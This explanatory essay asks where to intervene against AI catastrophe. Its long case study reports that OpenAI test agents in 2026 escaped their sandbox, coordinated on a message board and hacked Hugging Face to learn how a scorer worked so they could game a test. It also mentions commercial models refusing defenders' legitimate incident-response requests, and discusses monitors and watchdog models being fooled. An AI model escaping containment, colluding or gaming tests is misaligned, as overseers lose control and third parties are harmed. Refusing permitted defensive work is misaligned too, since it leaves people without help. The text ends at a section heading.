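# Where to intervene to prevent an AI catastrophe: the AI system, users, developers, companies, shareholders or competition

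## The chain from AI development to catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or worse, to which AI systems contribute materially. None has happened, so researchers reason about it through a causal chain, the series of conditions and decisions that could lead from AI development to the harm. A link is a part of that chain where someone could act. To lower the risk, a government could fund research on how AI systems behave, pursue the people who misuse them, inspect the companies that build them, or change the terms on which those companies compete. All of these take money and political effort, and there is no reason to expect them to reduce the risk equally.

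### What counts as a catastrophe

Published definitions of catastrophe differ widely in how much harm they require. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on companies that build the most advanced AI models, sets a low threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for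 events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity could eventually recover. It classes risks that rule out recovery as existential.

How much harm counts as a catastrophe affects which links look promising. After an attack with sixty victims, hospitals can treat the injured and legislators can learn from the failure. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so as the harm grows, measures that repair damage become less valuable and measures that prevent it become more valuable. California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident also leaves out disasters that develop slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces six kinds of risk step by step from the initial hazard to the resulting harm, treats gradual loss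 of control separately from sudden loss of control. A pathway is one route through the chain, and the same kind of catastrophe can have several.

### Six links

Six links run from the technology itself to the market around it.

- The AI system is software that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, and work on it can change what it is able to do and what it tends to do.
- The user is the person or organisation that sets the system to work, and action here can change what people attempt with it and how often they succeed.
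- The developer is the group of researchers and engineers who build and test the system, and action here can change how they train it and how early they notice a fault.
- The company employs the developers, and action here can change its budgets, its security and its decisions to release or hold back a product.
- Shareholders own the company and, with other investors, finance it, so action here can change which results its managers pursue and who those managers are.
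- Competition is the pressure that rival companies and countries put on one another, and action here can change how much caution any one of them can afford.

Many authors use "developer" for the whole company, as the California legislature did. Limiting the word to the people who build the system is useful because an engineer who finds a fault has different powers from an executive who decides whether to delay a launch. Governments are not on the list because they can act on any of the six from outside.

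Users can cause harm through misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. The system itself can go wrong through misalignment, which means pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users did not intend. A safeguard is a measure in or around the system meant to stop either one. For example, developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests for weapon designs, and a company can filter the chatbot's answers. Grey and Segerie add systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into society and which no single actor intended. They also warn that most real cases will mix these categories.

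### Two ways to draw the chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to particular victims. A company develops a general-purpose model that writes convincing text. The model diffuses, meaning it becomes available to various users. A criminal uses it to mass-produce messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the messages give the criminal access to sensitive files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

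Interventions can act between any two steps in the chain. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of measures. The first kind comes before development and diffusion, and changes which capabilities exist and who can get them. The second takes the capability as given and reduces the damage through avoidance, defence or remedy. Measures further from the harm are usually called upstream, and those closer to it downstream. An attack can still be stopped at a late step. For example, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief who got in would steal some worthless files. They also acknowledge that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, and that several ways of dividing them are equally valid. They advise choosing one use, harm or impact of interest and working out the other steps from there.

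The word "use" fits some pathways badly. In a footnote, Bernardi and colleagues say that "operation" would be more general, because in some cases of loss of control there need not be a user. If a system evades its operators and acts on its own, there is no user to identify, refuse or punish. The word is also awkward for their example of gradual loss of control, which involves very many users, none of whom need intend any harm. In that example, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better than human staff, until AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them effectively.

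The other drawing is a ladder of actors, with the AI system on the lowest rung and competition on the highest. Adding some invented details to the phishing case shows how it works. The AI system wrote the messages and the criminal asked for them. The developers had not checked whether the system would refuse such requests. The company had chosen a launch date that left no time to check, its investors wanted early revenue, and a rival had just announced a similar product. The sequence would include most of these conditions in its first two steps, "development" and "diffusion", without listing them separately.

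Safety researchers in other fields have for decades drawn accidents both as chains of events and as stacks of levels. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) compare the two approaches for radiation oncology in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. Chain models date from the 1930s, when Heinrich depicted an accident as a row of falling dominoes. Later models, such as the one Rasmussen proposed in 1997, stack the levels of a system from front-line staff up to government. Wong and Pawlicki argue that focusing on events draws attention to the most visible factors, which tend to be close to the accident. The stacked models also show influence running both up and down the levels. In one of the paper's examples, a worker acts unsafely partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the managers wrote it partly because staff had under-reported earlier problems.

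A grid devised by William Haddon, described in *A life course approach to injury prevention*, combines the two. It has the phases before, during and after an injury along one side and the person, the object and the surroundings along the other. For car crashes, speeding and speed limits both fall in the phase before the crash, but speeding goes under the driver and speed limits under the surroundings.

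### Proximate and structural causes

A proximate cause is the last act or failure before the harm. A structural cause is an incentive or arrangement that makes harmful choices likely whoever holds the position. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the danger would remain if someone else held the position. If an unusually reckless executive skipped a safety test, replacing that executive may solve the problem. If any executive would lose customers by waiting for the test, a replacement will probably skip it too.

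One structural cause is the hazard externality, the part of the danger a company creates that falls on others, so the company does not factor it into its decisions. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) presents structure, alongside accidents and misuse, as a way of looking at AI risk.

A single pathway normally contains both proximate and structural causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failings, and rogue AI systems that escape control. It then describes a case that involves three of them. A race pushes a company to develop quickly, the company saves money on information security, one of its systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. The proximate cause is what that person does with the system. The race is a structural cause, although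 the paper uses "proximate" more loosely and applies it to all four sources. Someone who began with the attacker would record this as a case of misuse and might overlook the company's spending on security.

### Cause, blame and leverage

People who ask what was responsible for a disaster may be asking what caused it, who is to blame, or where action would help most to prevent the next one. These questions can have different answers, as the example of a road death shows.

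Hauer (2019), in *Crash Causation Studies*, discusses an example from a study of truck crashes in which a car turns left at a traffic light on a four-lane road and a tow truck cannot avoid hitting it. Suppose the car's driver dies. The investigators attributed such a crash to the driver failing to look, or looking and not seeing, and recorded no vehicle or road factors. Hauer asks why not, and compares traffic signals that leave drivers turning left to judge a gap in the oncoming traffic with signals that hold that traffic back while they turn. A lower speed limit might have given the truck time to stop, and automatic braking might have kept the car out of its path.

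All six links can count as causes. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a test from legal theory in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. They treat a causal connection as necessary for legal liability or moral responsibility (with some complication where the law makes one party answer for another), but not as sufficient. They warn that people tend to scapegoat the human nearest to the harm, who may have had little control over it. Like most of the literature, they also hold that an AI system can cause harm but cannot bear legal or moral responsibility for it. If they are right, a search for someone to blame will pass over the AI system, whether or not it is a good place to intervene.

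Research on road crashes suggests that what most often causes accidents can differ from what would most often prevent them. A 1979 study that Hauer reviews attributed 92.6% of crashes to human causes, and a 2008 survey gave the driver as the critical reason in 94%. Hauer attributes such figures to the way cause is defined. Just before a crash, only the road users could still have prevented it, so a method that looks for the last failure will nearly always find a person. Doecke, Thompson and Stokes (2020), in *How do we prevent and mitigate crashes?*, analysed 116 injury crashes in South Australia and asked separately what had contributed to each one and what could have prevented it or made it less severe. Human error was the most common contributing factor, but the most common remedies were changes to roads and vehicles, such as roundabouts and automatic braking. They also considered reducing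 drink and drug driving important. These findings about remedies are investigators' judgements of what would have worked, not measured effects.

Hauer would judge a preventive measure by how often the factor it targets occurs, how hard that factor is to change, and how much a change would reduce the frequency and severity of crashes. Hauer (2020), in *Crash causation and prevention*, still defends the study of causes because knowing a cause directs the mind to possible remedies. Road-safety researchers have not settled the matter. *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), an editorial introducing a group of papers on the subject, reports that the papers often reach different conclusions.

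Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, hoping to find where intervention might work best. This is a sensible way to start, but here too the cause of a risk does not determine its remedy. Against malicious use, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for AI developers, none of which depends on changing the attacker's mind.

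### Limited effort and links that respond

A measure's leverage is how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe per unit of effort. This is (P₀ − P₁) / E, where P₀ is the probability without the measure, P₁ is the probability after other actors have responded to it, and E is the effort spent. Money and skilled people used on one link in the chain are not available for another, so a measure that helps a little can still be a poor choice. Lawyers and economists ask a related question when they look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, though that party may have no reason to act unless someone gives it one.

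The numbers in the formula are hard to estimate for AI. Road engineers can count thousands of crashes, but nobody can count AI catastrophes, so estimates of P₀ and P₁ rest on argument and on smaller incidents. The adjustment is also likely to be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard at one company blocks 80 of every 100 attempts to get help with an attack. If 60 of those 80 attempts then succeed with another model, the safeguard has stopped only 20. This movement of risk to another product, company or country when someone restricts one link is called displacement. Bernardi and colleagues give two reasons to expect some displacement: certain developers release models without safeguards, and even if some countries require safeguards, more permissive countries will probably remain.

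Pressure early in the chain can also undo safety work done later. In the case that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a race weakens a company's security, which lets a dangerous system fall into the wrong hands, however well its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. One condition can also weaken several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Wong and Pawlicki describe a clinic that adds a second physicist to check every treatment plan, but both physicists miss the same error because the clinic is too busy. A rushed launch could similarly weaken an AI company's testing, monitoring and security. More time would help all three, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that does not. Some proposals therefore seek a limit that binds all competing developers.

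## One incident traced through every link: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. The break-in was not a catastrophe, but both companies and a group of outside investigators published detailed accounts of it, so we can look for a cause at each of the six links.

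### The decisions and their dates

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The trouble started earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach without internet access. The agent kept trying to get round the restriction, and on 12 May another agent with a similar task left a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission.

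On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of that service, so they took it offline, closed the weakness they knew about and rebuilt it. The leaders overseeing the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

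By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs in response to an alert about unusual activity inside the company's network. On 20 July they connected that activity with the break-in.

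OpenAI ran the whole series of tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it first disclosed its part in the incident, on 21 July, it explained that it had left them off deliberately to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

### The AI system

The only independent evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at METR, which tests advanced AI models, and the other is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Among 533 agents active on the board during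 the attack, over 90% took part. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet they joined because it might help them and their "peers" cheat the test.

Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's July account of the motive, which was that the models were looking for test solutions. According to the joint report, within hours of finding one another the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI had not built that check into the scorer.

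OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account issued with the technical report, concludes that rewarding such behaviour in training may have contributed to the incident. It describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a high reward. In one training run behind the model that led the attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

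A model that stopped and reported a broken task would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI is now training its models to do this. In a test after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. Even a reduction that large might not have been enough, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and hundreds joined in once one of them had set up the main board.

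### Users

No customer was involved, so checking customers' identities or closing abusive accounts would not have stopped the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had set the agents to work, and none of the staff asked for a break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. According to OpenAI, the filter it applies to customers' requests would have flagged the ExploitGym tasks as dangerous. Using that filter would have prevented the break-in, but only by preventing the test. Outsiders cannot judge whether the prompt's wording encouraged the agents to persist, because the exact prompt is not public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

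Safeguards against misuse did hinder the people defending Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that commercial AI models refused to help them respond to the attack, so the defenders turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. A filter cannot easily distinguish an analyst studying an attack from a person planning one.

### Developers

The people who ran the tests gave the agents 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and that may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also let some agents work far longer on a task than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to use the board. Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have made the attack much less likely. But a test of a model's full ability needs tasks that no earlier model could do,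 and it is hard to tell in advance which of those can be solved.

Monitoring would have involved less of a trade-off. A filter that blocks attacks lowers a model's score, which is a reason to turn it off when measuring ability, but a monitor that only flags behaviour leaves the score unchanged. OpenAI already had automated systems that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

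Because the work was an internal test, the agents ran without customer filters, product instructions, automatic review of risky actions or monitoring of their reasoning. This was a common-cause failure, since all four protections were missing for the same reason. That left the restrictions on network access to contain the agents, and the agents found a way through.

### The company

By early July, people in different parts of OpenAI had noticed most of what they needed to know. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and on-call staff had seen the board again in June. The leaders handling the July failure did not have all of this information when testing resumed. A rule requiring staff to report such observations to someone with the authority to halt the tests might have prevented the incident. OpenAI has since begun to write one. For the most severe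 alerts, responders should now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Stopping the run on 27 June would have helped only if it had also led OpenAI to investigate the message board and postpone the later tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that started after 7 July. Acting on the observations in May might have achieved more. The model that led the attack was in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet, so an earlier halt could have changed both what it learned and what it could reach.

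OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue, or whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves. The board's Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings after the incident, but OpenAI does not say whether the committee had heard about the signs in May and June. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

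### Shareholders and competition

In the reports it published by the end of August 2026, OpenAI did not mention investors, revenue, launch dates or rivals as influences on any of these decisions. They may have played no part. A deadline may also explain why tests resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise, but nobody has published evidence of one. More information may come out through the courts or state governments. Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena to OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that other state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents.

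There is some indirect evidence. OpenAI said its new controls slowed its research, and it later paused some training. Caution therefore takes time, so pressure from rivals could have discouraged it. Axios also notes that OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. This suggests that the danger had a structural cause, which replacing the people at OpenAI would not have removed. That cause may not be competition, since the companies also use similar methods to train and test their models.

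A rule requiring every company to monitor its internal tests would have prevented the break-in if the monitoring had worked as OpenAI now expects. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It is harder to say what shareholders could have done, because there is no public evidence that they knew about the tests or influenced them.

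### Disagreement about the main failure

OpenAI treats the break-in as a failure of both alignment and security. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, summarised OpenAI's technical report in similar terms. OpenAI also lists its weak response to early warnings as a cause, but it writes more about how the models behaved and how it will contain them.

Several outside readers give the most weight to how OpenAI responded to earlier warnings. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew its agents were exploiting an internal service and still failed to add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also singles out the sequence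 of missed warnings as the most interesting part of the report. These readers rely on OpenAI's own chronology, so they disagree with the company mainly about which facts mattered most. Their strongest point is that by July OpenAI had direct evidence that its agents would attack the systems around them, yet it resumed the tests without the monitoring it now requires.

The METR and Redwood findings cannot settle this disagreement. METR has called for independent researchers to carry out root-cause analysis of AI incidents, which means identifying the conditions that would have prevented an incident had they been different. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish how the models behaved and which safeguards were active, then ask whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. This could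 take weeks or months.

METR and Redwood agreed on a much narrower scope with OpenAI. It covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not their training, the safeguards, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and found that it made errors.

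The evidence is therefore very uneven across the links. Outsiders have studied the AI system in detail, the facts about developers and the company come mainly from OpenAI, and there is almost no evidence on shareholders or competition. Ranking the causes by the amount of published evidence would put the AI system first, partly because that is the link OpenAI let the investigators examine.

### The limits of hindsight

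The claims about what would have stopped the break-in are judgements about a single event, and what happened at OpenAI in early July is a reason not to rely on them too much. Its staff closed the weakness that agents had just used, but agents found a different one within about two days.

Some changes would have prevented the break-in without making the models any safer. If the agents had been told that the scorer did not check how they obtained their answers, they could have submitted the answers they already had, with little reason to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI would then have recorded false test scores and might not have learned that its models would carry out such an attack.

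The alert of 27 June also looks clearer now than it did to the people on call. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts were harmless, so we cannot tell how much useful testing a stricter rule would have interrupted. The next incident may also begin outside a laboratory. If a criminal used a released model to attack a hospital, removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's tests would not help. Customer filters could stop such an attack, although they could have stopped this break-in only by cancelling the test.

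## How to compare places to intervene

A measure can work on one pathway and fail on another. Comparing links therefore means adding up a measure's effects on every pathway it affects, then allowing for how other people respond to it. The worked examples show how to do this with simple probability. Their probabilities are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

### One pathway

Suppose that a pathway leads to catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. Its probability is

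P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the probability of the first step and each later p is the probability of that step once all the earlier ones have happened. Take a misuse pathway with four steps. There is a 50% chance that a company releases a model able to help with a weapon, a 40% chance that a malicious group then tries to use it, a 30% chance that the group gets past the safeguards and builds the weapon, and a 50% chance that defences against the attack fail. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

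Halving any one of the four figures reduces the total to 1.5%, whether the change comes at the start, when the company decides on a release, or at the end, when a health service tries to contain an outbreak. But some figures may take more money or effort to halve than others, and nobody may know how to halve some of them.

Acting on an early step can also change the later probabilities. Suppose that out of 100 would-be attackers, 50 are amateurs, who would succeed 10% of the time, and 50 are experts, who would succeed 50% of the time. Without any intervention, 30 attackers succeed. A filter that turns away every amateur halves the number of attackers but reduces successful attacks by only a sixth, to 25, because the experts remain.

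The number of steps depends on the harm. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a route to extinction in which a hazardous activity begins and spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and humanity does not recover. Stored food or seed banks could therefore lower the risk of extinction while barely changing the risk of mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. They also warn against using a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access for every kind of AI risk, because the importance of these factors varies between pathways. For example, a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

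Multiplying probabilities also assumes that events run in one direction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* contrasts linear pathways, such as a terrorist using a capable model to make a weapon, with non-linear ones that involve feedback loops and cascading failures. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which minor failures in a complex, tightly coupled system interact in ways nobody foresaw. An AI race could have a feedback loop if one company's early release pushes a rival to hurry, and the rival's release pushes the first company to go faster still. The formula is therefore a better guide to misuse than to competition. The paper recommends traditional risk management for linear pathways. For non-linear ones, it suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks at how a whole system controls its parts.

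### Several pathways

Suppose we add two more pathways, so that the risk is 3% from misuse, 2% from an AI system escaping its operators, and 1% from an AI accident in critical infrastructure. The total risk is about 6%.

Suppose a rule on screening users would halve the misuse risk, removing 1.5 percentage points, and leave the other two risks unchanged. A slower release schedule would give developers more time to find faults of every kind, and would cut all three risks by 30%. It would remove 0.9 points from misuse, 0.6 from escape and 0.3 from accidents, or 1.8 in total. The slower schedule reduces misuse less than screening does, but it removes more risk overall because hurried testing contributes to all three risks.

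The reduction in risk is the size of the cut multiplied by the combined probability of the pathways that contain the link. The best argument for working on conditions such as competition is therefore that they could contribute to many pathways. But this argument depends on how the risk is distributed. If misuse accounted for 4.5 of the 6 points, screening would remove 2.25 points, more than the 1.8 that the slower schedule would still remove.

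It also depends on whether the link is part of each pathway. A university group under no commercial pressure might publish a dangerous model because its members believe in open research. Reducing competition between companies would do little to prevent that release, so we should not count this pathway among those that competition contributes to.

### How other people respond

Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step in a pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires checking for alternative routes. Displacement to such routes can change which measure is better. Suppose that when careful companies slow their releases, customers and investors move to faster rivals, undoing half of the benefit. The slower schedule then removes 0.9 points instead of 1.8, which is less than the 1.5 that screening removes.

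| Measure | Points removed with no displacement | Points removed if displacement undoes half |
|---|---|---|
| Screening that halves misuse | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Slower releases that cut all three risks by 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The order reverses only if displacement reduces the effect of the slower schedule more than it reduces the effect of screening. If criminals who fail the screening also turn to another model, and screening loses half its benefit too, the slower schedule is ahead again. The comparison therefore has to account for displacement of both measures. If screening loses nothing to displacement, the slower schedule stays ahead as long as it loses less than a sixth of its effect.

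Displacement can increase total risk, for example if a rule drives dangerous work from a careful company to a careless one. Other responses reduce risk, as when a company publishes a good monitoring method and its rivals adopt it. Estimating P₁, the probability after others have responded, requires predicting both kinds of response.

### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies tend to use several safeguards at once, which safety engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the value of this approach depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and harm requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

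Most real safeguards probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Take a test before release and a monitor afterwards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose that commercial pressure is present 20% of the time. Under pressure, staff rush the test and neglect the monitor, so each fails 40% of the time. Otherwise each fails only 2.5% of the time. The probability that both fail is

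0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325

or about 3.3%. Each safeguard on its own still fails 10% of the time on average, so someone who checked them separately would not discover that they fail together three times as often as expected.

Halving how often the pressure occurs would lower the figure to about 1.7%. Making both safeguards perfect in calm conditions would lower it only to 3.2%, because nearly all the joint failures happen under pressure. A company that tests its safeguards when nobody is in a hurry may therefore learn little about the conditions that matter most.

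Reducing pressure may not always be the best remedy. If both safeguards failed 20% of the time under pressure instead of 40%, they would fail together less than 1% of the time overall, even if pressure were just as common as before. Giving the final decision to an inspector with no stake in the launch date might achieve this. Safeguards may also share a cause of failure other than pressure, as when OpenAI left four protections out of its tests because the work was internal.

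Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. The techniques that companies can adopt most cheaply, such as training on ratings of the model's answers from humans or from another AI system, share almost all of these weaknesses because they fit into the same standard way of training a model. Six of the seven techniques might fail if a system learns to behave well in training but behaves dangerously in new situations.

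This makes a mediocre safeguard valuable if its failures are unrelated to those of the existing safeguards. Suppose a company has one safeguard that fails 10% of the time. If it added a second that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both would fail together 3% of the time. If it instead added one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first fails too, both would fail together 5% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer techniques with different weaknesses to techniques that fail less often.

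Under one of the seven conditions, a technique can fail because developers are reluctant to accept its "safety tax", which is Dung and Mai's term for the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. They expect private laboratories to avoid the techniques with the highest safety tax because they fear falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue these techniques more easily. If they are right, competition affects which safeguards companies adopt as well as how carefully they use them.

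Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on theoretical judgement, and they did not measure how often the techniques fail together. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and regulation, although they think these measures are promising extra layers because they differ so much from training techniques.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers can argue that a set of safeguards is adequate. In one example, a catastrophe happens only if an AI agent and the two "watchdog" models that check its work all misbehave at once. The developers first measure how often each model misbehaves independently and show that these lapses are unlikely to coincide. They then list possible shared causes, such as the models cooperating or the agent finding a trick that fools both watchdogs, and argue that each is unlikely. The weak point of this argument is that developers can rule out only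 the shared causes they have thought of, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand in early July that their agents were communicating.

### A map of the actors

These calculations show what to compare, but not what a real measure would cost or how people would evade it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives legislators a more practical checklist. It divides the route from computer chip to harm into seven stages and gives the arguments for and against acting at each.

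| Stage | A reason to act there | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Very few firms make the most advanced chips | Buyers find other suppliers |
| Cloud computing providers | They already measure use and can cut it off at once | Developers move to providers abroad |
| Data suppliers | Correcting faults early stops them from spreading | Developers use offshore data brokers |
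| Model developers | A flaw in one model can pass into many products | Developers tune models to pass the required tests |
| Companies that deploy applications | They know how people use the product | Products fall between two regulators |
| Platforms, such as online marketplaces and social networks | They may be the last chance to stop a purchase or a post | Users switch to less regulated platforms |
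| End users | They often control the immediate risk | Users hide behind anonymous accounts |

The map divides the supply of AI more finely than the six links do, separating the firms that build models from those that turn them into products. It also includes businesses that may have nothing to do with AI, such as a marketplace where someone could buy chemicals. It has no stage for shareholders or competition, though Curl and Rozenshtein note that rivalry can lead developers to cut corners on safety.

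They also give seven factors for designing a measure:

- whether it prevents harm or responds to it
- whether it strengthens defence or weakens attackers
- how it affects the concentration of power
- how blunt it is
- how easily officials can enforce it
- who could avoid the harm most cheaply
- whether regulation is the right tool at all

The factors often conflict. For example, encouraging companies to release models that anyone can download would spread power more widely, but it would also make it harder to restrict attackers and enforce rules. Curl and Rozenshtein do not say how to weigh the factors against each other or recommend particular policies. Their primer covers deepfakes, biased hiring software and addictive chatbots as well as weapons, so a measure that does well on their checklist may not be good at preventing a catastrophe. But like Grey and Segerie, they value prevention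 more when a harm is hard to reverse.

### Bluntness and enforcement

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that measures become blunter the further upstream they apply. A limit on advanced chips restricts medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development, because the seller of a chip cannot tell which use the buyer intends. A company that runs a particular application knows much more about its customers and can forbid one use while allowing the rest. But to do so it has to monitor what they do, which is expensive at scale and may invade their privacy.

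A restriction that covers many pathways cannot depend on the details of each one, so it will also affect harmless uses. The research and products lost as a result should count towards E, the effort or cost of the measure. Once we include them, an upstream measure may have less leverage than a narrow one, even if it removes more risk.

Whether it matters that a restriction is blunt depends on the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of producing child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context, so a general restriction loses nothing of value. But they think most dangerous abilities also have legitimate uses. Detailed knowledge of virology, for example, could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, depending on who has it and why.

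The main questions about enforcement are whether officials can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule, and whether the consequences are serious enough to deter violations. Officials can fairly easily check whether a company submitted a model for review before release. Checking whether its internal safety practices match its public promises is much harder, and requires audits, investigations or employees willing to report what they have seen. Enforcement also requires an agency with the legal authority, expertise and budget to act.

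Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. They infer that governments may gain more by improving detection than by raising fines. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of a $500,000 fine both have an expected cost of $100,000, but the research suggests that people respond more strongly to the likelier fine. This finding may apply less to companies than to individual offenders, because companies employ lawyers and accountants to calculate expected costs.

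A rule that officials cannot enforce may be worse than no rule. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that it can create an illusion of oversight and burdens those who obey while others ignore it. Enforcement is easier when a few large companies dominate an industry, because officials have fewer companies to watch. Where new firms can enter easily, a rule that binds only the established ones may shift business to less scrupulous providers. Ordinary law cannot reach some actors, including foreign governments and anonymous attackers, and an AI system acting on its own cannot pay damages. In such cases Curl and Rozenshtein see more value in controlling chips and cloud computing, which a few identifiable companies supply.

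### The least-cost avoider

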